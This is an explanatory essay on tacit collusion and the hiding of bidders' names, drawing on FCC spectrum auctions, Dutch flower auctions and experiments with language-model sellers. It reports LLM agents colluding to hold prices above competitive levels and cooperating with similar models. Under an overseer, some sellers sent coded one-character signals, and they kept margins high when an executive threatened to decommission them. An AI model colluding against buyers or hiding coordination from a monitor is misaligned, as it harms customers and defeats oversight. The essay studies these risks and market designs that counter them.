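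A cartel can survive without names, just as strangers can sustain fair dealing through contagious punishment, but one lapse may then start a price war. It also matters how reliably members notice a lapse. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model two sellers that return to competitive prices for good once they detect a price cut, which happens with probability ρ. With the payoffs used so far (2 each if both keep prices high, 1 each if both compete, 3 for a lone undercutter), their condition for stable collusion becomes

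δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ).

If sellers notice every cut, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for any two agents that always meet each other. It rises to 0.67 if they notice half the cuts and to 0.91 if they notice one in ten.

### Bidders who punished one another in public

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licences to use radio frequencies since 1994. Bidding takes place in rounds and stays open on every licence until a round passes without a new bid. For years, the FCC published all bids and the bidders' names after each round.

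*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) examines an auction of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. In one contest, US West and McLeod kept outbidding each other for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. US West then bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 for 35 rounds. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that it was being punished for bidding on Rochester, and it had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester once more, US West punished it in another market with a bid that also ended in 378, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

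Cramton and Schwartz found 37 such episodes, and in 23 of them bidders used market numbers as a code. In 19 of the 37, the bidder that retaliated won the licence it wanted soon afterwards. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks of licences open to all bidders, these six paid $2.50 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34.

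Prices were not noticeably lower in the markets where a signal had worked. Cramton and Schwartz argue that this doesn't show signalling was harmless, because bidders send signals where competition is strongest, and a credible threat can lower prices in markets where nobody has to carry it out. But their evidence is circumstantial, and they relied partly on their own judgement to decide which bids were retaliation.

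The FCC first removed the code by making bidders pick an amount from a short menu, which left no spare digits to write in. But retaliation works without a code if bidders can see each other's names. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes a case from 2006, when Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii. T-Mobile reclaimed Hawaii and in the same round outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, a market where T-Mobile bid only once. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again.

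### What happened when the regulator hid the names

TV Technology's *FCC OK's secret bids on spectrum* reports that before the 2006 auction, the FCC compromised with the wireless industry by agreeing to hide bidders' names only if competition looked weak. The FCC measured competition as the ratio of the spectrum that bidders were eligible to bid for to the spectrum on sale, and set the cut-off at 3. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public. In the next big auction, in 2008, the FCC knew the bidders' names but hid them until the end.

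Bajari and Yeo searched both auctions for apparent retaliation, using stricter and looser definitions.

| | 2006, names published | 2008, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All bids | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Apparent retaliation, loosest definition | 317 | 275 |
| Apparent retaliation, strictest definition | 38 | 17 |

Under the strictest definition, the rate fell from about 23 episodes per 10,000 bids to about 5. The drop is large, but it comes from a single pair of auctions with different licences and bidders. The number of amounts a bidder could choose from also fell, from nine to three or one. A bidder that couldn't see names would have had to guess whom to punish, so many of the 17 episodes in 2008 were probably coincidences. Some of the 38 in 2006 probably were too. Bajari and Yeo say the comparison can't establish that hiding the names reduced collusion.

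Li and Plott (2009) ran laboratory auctions designed to encourage collusion. In *Tacit collusion in auctions and conditions for its facilitation and prevention*, they report that once collusion had developed, it was very robust to rule changes that should have weakened it. Hiding names from the start may therefore work better than hiding them after a cartel has formed.

Anonymous bidding deprives bidders of useful information. Bajari and Yeo report that MetroPCS and others objected to it on behalf of small firms, which point to rival bidders to assure their lenders that a licence is worth its price. Cramton, who had documented the signalling, wrote to the FCC on behalf of AT&T that anonymous bidding would make the auction less efficient. A bidder may also want to know what technology the holders of neighbouring licences will use. According to RCR Wireless, the FCC replied that the choice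 of technology mattered less with newer, more flexible equipment, and that bidders would still see the winning amounts and the number of bids on each licence.

*Information Transparency in B2B Auction Markets* (Lu, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence about prices, from a field experiment at the Dutch flower auctions. For about three weeks in 2012, the researchers removed winners' names from the screen at one site's chrysanthemum auction, though the auction's own log still recorded them. Prices rose by about 6% relative to a site 60 kilometres away that kept showing names. The researchers considered whether the change had broken up collusion among buyers, but found more support for the explanation that buyers had been copying the low bids of competitors they recognised and could no longer do so without names. Hiding names can thus make a market more competitive even if nobody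 was colluding.

### Language models as sellers

Keppo and colleagues had copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. They told each agent to maximise its long-term profit and didn't mention collusion. Two sellers settled at an average price of $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price of $1.47 and not far below the $1.92 a monopolist would charge. The sellers often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written reasoning. When one seller couldn't see the other's past prices, the average price was only 7% above the competitive price, in line with the formula above.

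Adding a third seller made collusion worse, but prices fell as more sellers joined. Prices were 36% above the two-seller competitive level with three sellers, 11% above it with four and 3% above it with five, and the group of five never settled on a common price. A designer who worries about collusion may therefore reduce it more by admitting a fifth seller than by keeping three sellers and hiding their names.

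*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) also let sellers message one another. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. When sellers could exchange messages, a model that read their reasoning found significantly more attempts to coordinate. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Messaging didn't clearly raise sellers' profits either, since sellers who ask high prices can lose trades.

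In both experiments, agents could identify their rivals, at least in part. With two sellers, any price that isn't an agent's own must be its rival's. In the metal market, every message came with its sender's name. Neither experiment varied whether agents could identify their rivals, so neither shows how much hiding names would reduce collusion between language models. A direct test could run the metal market with lasting names, with names that change every round, and with no names, keeping the prices and messages otherwise the same.

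### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Besides recognising a peer by name, agents might cooperate because they know what kind of agent it is, such as another copy of the same model. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, two players received 10 points each and could put any number of them into a pool. The pool grew by 60% and was split equally, so each point a player put in returned 0.8 points to that player.

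The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself. The second statement was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. In the first study, the researchers reminded each model of its stated opponent before every round and asked for its reasoning. In the second, they reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and asked only for a number. The table shows how many more points per round the models contributed when they were told they were playing themselves than when they were told they were playing another AI agent.

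| Model | Both told to put the group first, study 1 | Same, study 2 | Both told to be selfish, study 1 | Same, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the label made selfish models more generous and public-spirited models less generous. Most of the effect disappeared in the second study, and it reversed for selfish Llama and Qwen3.

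In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if it knew it was playing copies of itself and was told to put the group first. This knowledge did not increase its contributions when it was told to be selfish. Among the other models, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more and Llama contributed less when told to be selfish, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. These models are now old. They rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were playing themselves, so the cause is unclear. I conclude only that telling a model it is playing itself can matter, and that the effect depends heavily on the instructions.

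### Cooperation by similarity

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to their partner. The models then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

An agent that takes the score seriously might reason as follows. With probability b, my partner decides as I do, and otherwise it defects. If I cooperate, I get 2 with probability b and 0 otherwise, an average of 2b. If I defect, it defects either way and I get 1. So cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because the agent's choice is evidence of its partner's. It is unsound under causal decision theory, because the agent's choice doesn't influence its partner's, and the agent gets one more point by defecting whatever its partner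 does.

The results also varied by model. Without any mention of similarity, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often giving the causal argument as its reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Each figure is based on only ten decisions.

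Many of the models acted on the score even when it was meaningless. The researchers told five of them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored it. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. An agent that can present a forged score could therefore persuade others to cooperate and then cheat them.

The researchers also computed real scores from the models' answers to existing tests. On a scale from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate), payoffs ranged from 0.02, when the score came from agreement on a very hard exam, to 0.80, when it came from models judging one another's explanations on a personality test. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediators and contracts both did slightly better than the best versions. Kundu and colleagues rank those versions alongside contracts and above mediators, but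 they seem to compare their prisoner's dilemma results with CoopEval's averages over four games.

This kind of cooperation is worrying in a market because two sellers that run on the same model could both keep prices high at their first meeting, without messages, memory or names. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, though they didn't test pricing. They also found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

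Hiding sellers' names doesn't stop copies of the same model from colluding, and hiding which model each seller runs on helps only if copies are a minority. For example, a seller's model might also run a share s of its rivals. If copies always choose as the seller does, all other rivals defect, and the seller can't tell which rivals are copies, it earns 2s on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When s is 30%, it should therefore defect, though with labels it could cooperate with copies. When s is 80%, it should cooperate with everyone, though with labels it could defect against the rivals that aren't copies. In that case, hiding the models doesn't prevent collusion and may even extend it.

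Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In the pricing experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model still reached prices 21% above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Prices rose much less, by 2% to 8%, when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program. In the metal market, a mixed group of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers had an average price between those of the two single-model groups.

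### A preference for machine-written text

An agent can favour its own kind without meaning to cooperate with anyone. In a 2025 PNAS paper, Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, where a person had described one option and a language model the other. The models tended to prefer the option that a model had described.

A purchasing agent with this bias would send more orders to suppliers that let a model write their listings, even if their parts were no better. The agent wouldn't need a label saying who wrote each listing, because it could respond to the style of the text, much as judges in an earlier section favoured their own models' answers with the names hidden. A designer could have suppliers fill in a form with fixed fields for price, material and delivery date. That would remove most of the style, but also any useful information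 that doesn't fit the form.

### Names that only the overseer can see

In both the 2008 spectrum auction and the flower experiment, participants couldn't identify one another, but whoever ran the market could identify all of them. This makes it harder for bidders to punish particular rivals, while the operator can still investigate and can fine or exclude the owner of a bidder that breaks the rules.

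Hiding agents' identities from one another suits rivals better than trading partners. Suppliers bidding for the same order have few legitimate reasons to recognise each other, but the buyer needs to know which supplier sent shoddy parts. A market can show a supplier's record to buyers and hide it from rivals. This fails if a supplier can register as a buyer and look up its rivals, so the market also has to check who is behind each account.

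Agents may reveal their identities even when the market hides their names. One bidder in the 1996 auction, NorthCoast, ended many of its bids in "011" as a signature. It didn't need the signature because the auction published bidders' names, but the digits would have identified it just as well if names had been hidden. Language-model agents have far more room for such marks in the messages they write. Hiding names therefore works only if the market also restricts what agents can send one another. Even then, it achieves little if there are only two sellers or if the companies behind the agents can telephone each other.

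The overseer also has to act on what it knows. In one version of the metal market, an overseer agent read the sellers' messages, and the sellers knew that collusion could cost them their licences. The average price fell from $90.52 to $86.24. After the overseer limited messages to five characters, some sellers sent "~" or "↓", apparently to propose holding or lowering prices. Oversight had little effect when a message from the seller's chief executive demanded healthy margins and threatened to decommission the agent. The price was then about $96 with or without the overseer.

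Collusion by type calls for different monitoring, because it may involve no messages or retaliation. An overseer that knows which model each seller runs on can compare prices when competing sellers run on the same model and when they run on different ones. It could also assign sellers to orders at random, so that the kind of order couldn't explain a difference in price. The purchasers can't make this comparison if they see only names and prices, just as the employees in Anthropic's market couldn't tell that a weaker model was getting them worse deals.
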